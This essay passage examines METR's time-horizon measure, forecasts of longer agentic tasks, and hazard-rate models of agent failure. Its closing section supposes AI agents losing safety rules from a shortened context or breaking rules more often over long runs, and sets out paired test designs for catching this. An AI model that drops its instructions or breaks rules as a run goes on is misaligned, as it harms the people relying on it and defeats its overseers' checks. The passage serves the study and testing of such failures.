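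An agent might ignore an instruction still in its context because its attention is diluted, but the HORIZON labels describe only behaviour, so they can't establish that cause. If the software has cut the instruction from the context, the cause is missing information. A long task also doesn't have to involve long inputs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the number of steps in a task and the amount of text a model can read as independent properties. On six benchmarks, *You don't need long context* (2026) had agents summarise their work whenever the text reached a set limit. Leading closed models did about as well with short contexts as with long ones, so the length of the text was probably not their main obstacle on those tasks.

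The robot that didn't put down its cube is the example least like the small transformers, because an agent combining two real tasks also has to work out how they affect each other. In experiments on addition or parity, the rule is the same at every length, so a model that has learned it doesn't need to learn anything new for longer inputs.

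## What does this imply for forecasts of longer agentic tasks?

Forecasts about AI agents involve two kinds of extrapolation that are easy to confuse. One uses a model's results on short tasks to predict how it will do on long ones. The other uses the results of successive models to predict how well later models will do. Forecasters often base both on the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR.

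### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, not to how long the agent can work.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-processor code takes 8 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted its results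 with the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the decline. With β = 1, an agent succeeds 80% of the time at a quarter of its horizon and 20% of the time at four times its horizon. The measured 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

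### The trend across models

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across all the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. Progress then sped up: *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot later showed a doubling every four months. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year, compared with less than fourfold when doubling takes 207 days.

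Forecasts based on the older trend have been too cautious. In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

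The speed of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error would scale every model's horizon by the same factor, so it wouldn't change the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would change it, and the data don't rule one out. This kind of error might arise, for example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

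None of this shows that a model can extrapolate, because the trend compares different models. Newer ones have had much more reinforcement learning, probably on longer tasks. A task that was out of distribution for one model may be in distribution for a later one. A series of small transformers trained on 10-, 20- and 40-digit sums would also show a rising trend, even if each failed one digit past its training range.

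So the trend could continue without any extrapolation, as long as developers can keep supplying longer training tasks. That is harder for some kinds of work, because reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success. Newsroom America notes that this signal is often missing in work like choosing a research direction. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment. The models designed AI evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast for programming may therefore not hold for research as a whole.

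### A tenfold jump is not always the same size

A steady doubling time suggests steady progress only if tasks get harder by about the same amount each time the time humans need for them doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

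With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did, on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

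This affects the historical trend more than the current estimates, because leading models passed the flat stretch some time ago, but the same thing could happen again with longer tasks. METR's tasks in this dataset take people at most 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for models than week-long ones, horizons will rise sharply without a matching gain in ability, whereas if difficulty starts rising faster, horizons will stall even as models keep improving.

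Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates followed METR's original plot almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. The plot's steady rise may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of how long a task a model can complete.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

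The other kind of extrapolation predicts how a single agent will do on longer tasks, such as how often an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks will succeed on eight-hour tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life:

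p = 2^(−t / h)

This is the compounding of independent errors, measured in minutes of human time instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

If the success rate falls exponentially with task length, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. He also found that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

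People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, mistakenly halving the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average may combine people of different ability.

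The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. At eight times the 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.4%, while METR's curve with β = 1 gives 11%. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings later, or two years if the horizon doubles every four months. With METR's curve and β = 0.8, the 99% horizon is about 1/300 of the 50% horizon, and the delay is just over eight doublings, or nearly three years. Kwa and colleagues could not reliably measure horizons even at 95%, so the data hardly constrain forecasts of the 99% horizon.

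Later analyses favoured a falling hazard. Fergus Hamilton fitted a curve of the form

p = e^(−(t / s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a smaller κ means a hazard that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If that were true, an agent that had survived the first hours of a long task would be less likely to fail in the next one.

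### Why the curve can't show a falling hazard

But the curve compares different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that these differences in difficulty alone can produce the curves that Hamilton and Ord interpreted as a falling hazard.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and the chance is 10%. The hazard, or rate of failure, is constant within each task.

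| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 6% |

The average falls much more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would think the agent became less likely to fail as it went on. Ord pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

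The same idea can reproduce METR's curve exactly. Let every task have its own constant hazard λ, and let these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) · h · e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t / h)

where the integral runs over all positive λ. This is METR's curve with β = 1. Other distributions of hazards give the curves with smaller β.

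Zhao's result goes further. Let a task of length t have the success rate

e^(−Z · (t / s)^k)

where Z is the difficulty of the particular task and k describes how the hazard changes within it. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above 1. Zhao proved that METR's curve with steepness β is compatible with every k of at least β, if Z may have any distribution that is the same at all task lengths. With β = 0.8, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. Measuring the curve more precisely would not help, since all three cases predict exactly the same curve.

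The curve is enough to forecast the average success rate on similar tasks. The hazard matters for decisions about a particular task, such as whether to let an agent continue or to split its work into shorter pieces.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives some of the missing information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if it is easy and 1% of the time if it is hard. The average is 41%, which is also the success rate of a single run at two hours. The two figures must be equal if each task's hazard is constant, because two one-hour runs then involve the same total risk as one two-hour run. A single run reaches that total before two hours if the hazard rises during the task, and after two hours if it falls.

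In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on the same task have the same outcome more often than task length can explain. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If every task of a given length were equally hard, the figure would be about 60%.

When Zhao applied the two-run comparison to these data, no version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. Many versions pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older dataset and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. But this result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. It could also be partly an artefact, because runs that fail together for technical reasons make the hazard seem to rise. The data therefore don't establish that the hazard rises, though they give little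 support to the view that it falls.

### The same steps in a longer task

Even with repeated runs, estimating a hazard from METR's data requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the early part of a long task is as easy for the agent as the same steps would be if they were the whole task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. It may get through the first 24 steps of the longer task 90% of the time and then the rest 67% of the time, which would mean a rising hazard. Or the longer task may make every step harder, so that the agent gets through each half 77% of the time at a constant hazard. The final scores are the same in both cases. Zhao proved that final scores alone can't be used to reject the assumption that early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, as long as the scores fit some model in which it holds. They usually still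 fit one when longer tasks make their own early steps harder, because success then just falls faster with length.

To test the assumption, Zhao used a task in which every step can be checked. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers, a and b, and repeatedly computes

xₖ = aₖ · xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

with all results between 0 and 9. Each short task is exactly the first half of a long one. Zhao ran four experiments with plans fixed in advance, each on 100 new problems with eight attempts per problem and length. The models could reason before they answered.

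| Experiment | Model | Steps scored | Task lengths | Drop in the longer task, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 (two sampling settings) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended at step 24, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. The assumption failed in all four experiments.

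With Qwen's recommended settings, the first 18 steps were almost as reliable in the long task as in the short one, but on steps 19 to 24 the failure rate rose from 1.8% to 13.4%.

Most of the effect in Qwen came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. Giving the model the long lists but asking for only 24 results lowered its score by 11.5 points compared with the short lists. Asking for all 48 results made little further difference. In gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results also contributed. Longer lists also led Qwen to write longer reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether it had more trouble finding the right number or keeping track of its own work.

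These experiments also measured hazards within a run, without the prefix assumption, by comparing success on the first half of a long task with success on the whole task. If the hazard had been constant or falling on every problem, the success rate over all 48 steps would have been at least as high as the average, across problems, of the squared success rate over the first 24. Qwen's success rate was about 50 to 63 percentage points below that bound, and gpt-oss-20b's was 13 points below the equivalent bound for 96 steps. The hazard therefore rose on at least some of the problems in this task.

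When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, Qwen's error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting a long task into shorter ones could therefore raise success rates, but someone has to verify the intermediate results.

The experiments show that the assumption can fail badly at lengths far inside a model's training window. They cover only two fairly small open models and an artificial task without tools, so they don't establish that it fails for METR's tasks. An evaluator who wants to extrapolate from short tasks should first test the assumption by recording whether a run is still on track at fixed points and by giving some tasks in both a short and a long version.

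### From small transformers to agents

The results on small transformers cannot be applied directly to agents, because human time, the length of the text and the number of dependent steps are different quantities, and no fixed rate converts one into another. If a model fails at twice its training length, that does not imply that an agent trained on eight-hour tasks will fail at sixteen-hour ones.

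How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The text an agent had to read and the steps it had to take were the same in both cases. An agent could therefore have a horizon of one hour or of more than five on the same work, depending on which group was timed.

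This may help explain a large discrepancy that Ramez Naam described in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He compared 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, which he estimated for matching models from a general index of benchmark scores. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length. But if the companies rated tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, that alone could account for much of the gap. Either way, a horizon measured on one set of tasks can be a poor forecast for another set, even when the tasks are nominally the same length.

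Text length and depth limit agents less directly than they limit small transformers, because agents can summarise their work, store results in files and run programs. Longer agentic tasks also tend to involve different work from shorter ones, so an eight-hour programming project is not equivalent to fifty nine-minute bug fixes.

The multiples from the small experiments, such as 2.5 times the training length for addition with index hints, therefore can't be used to predict how far agents will extrapolate. But for agents too, good results inside the tested range don't guarantee similar behaviour outside it. In small transformers, even training runs that differ only in their seed can diverge outside that range. A smooth trend across many models still leaves this uncertainty about the next one, especially on tasks longer than any METR has tested.

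### Does good conduct last through long runs?

The same problem affects safety tests. An agent that keeps to its goal and follows its instructions for ten minutes may not do so for ten hours.

Kwa and colleagues provide some direct evidence on persistence. They read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 kept repeating actions that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. So the later model adapted better to setbacks without being more persistent. The comparison is rough, because o1's failures were on harder tasks, and both models are now old.

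Agents can also forget their instructions, which was one type of failure in the HORIZON tests of long tasks. Software that shortens an agent's context could also remove a safety rule. If self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make arithmetic mistakes after earlier ones, it might also make a model more likely to break a rule again after breaking it once, although the self-conditioning experiments measured accuracy and not conduct.

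Short tests also can't rule out a high risk of violations in long runs, even if an agent's conduct doesn't get worse over time. Suppose an agent breaks no rules in 300 short runs. We can then be 95% confident that its chance of breaking a rule in a short run is below 1%. If the risk stays constant over time, the chance of a violation in a run 50 times as long could still be almost 40%.

That calculation assumes the risk is the same in every situation. If the agent instead always breaks the rule in 1% of situations and never in the rest, a longer run that stays in the same situation adds no risk. A test that tries each situation once can't distinguish the two cases, for the same reason that METR's curve can't reveal the hazard, but a test that repeats each situation several times can.

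Zhao's paired design would also work for testing conduct. To see whether the prospect of a longer task changes early behaviour, an evaluator could give an agent the same opening in a short and a long task and check at the same point in both whether it is still following the rule. To test behaviour late in a long run, the evaluator must either run the agent for that long or start it from a realistic record of many hours of earlier work.
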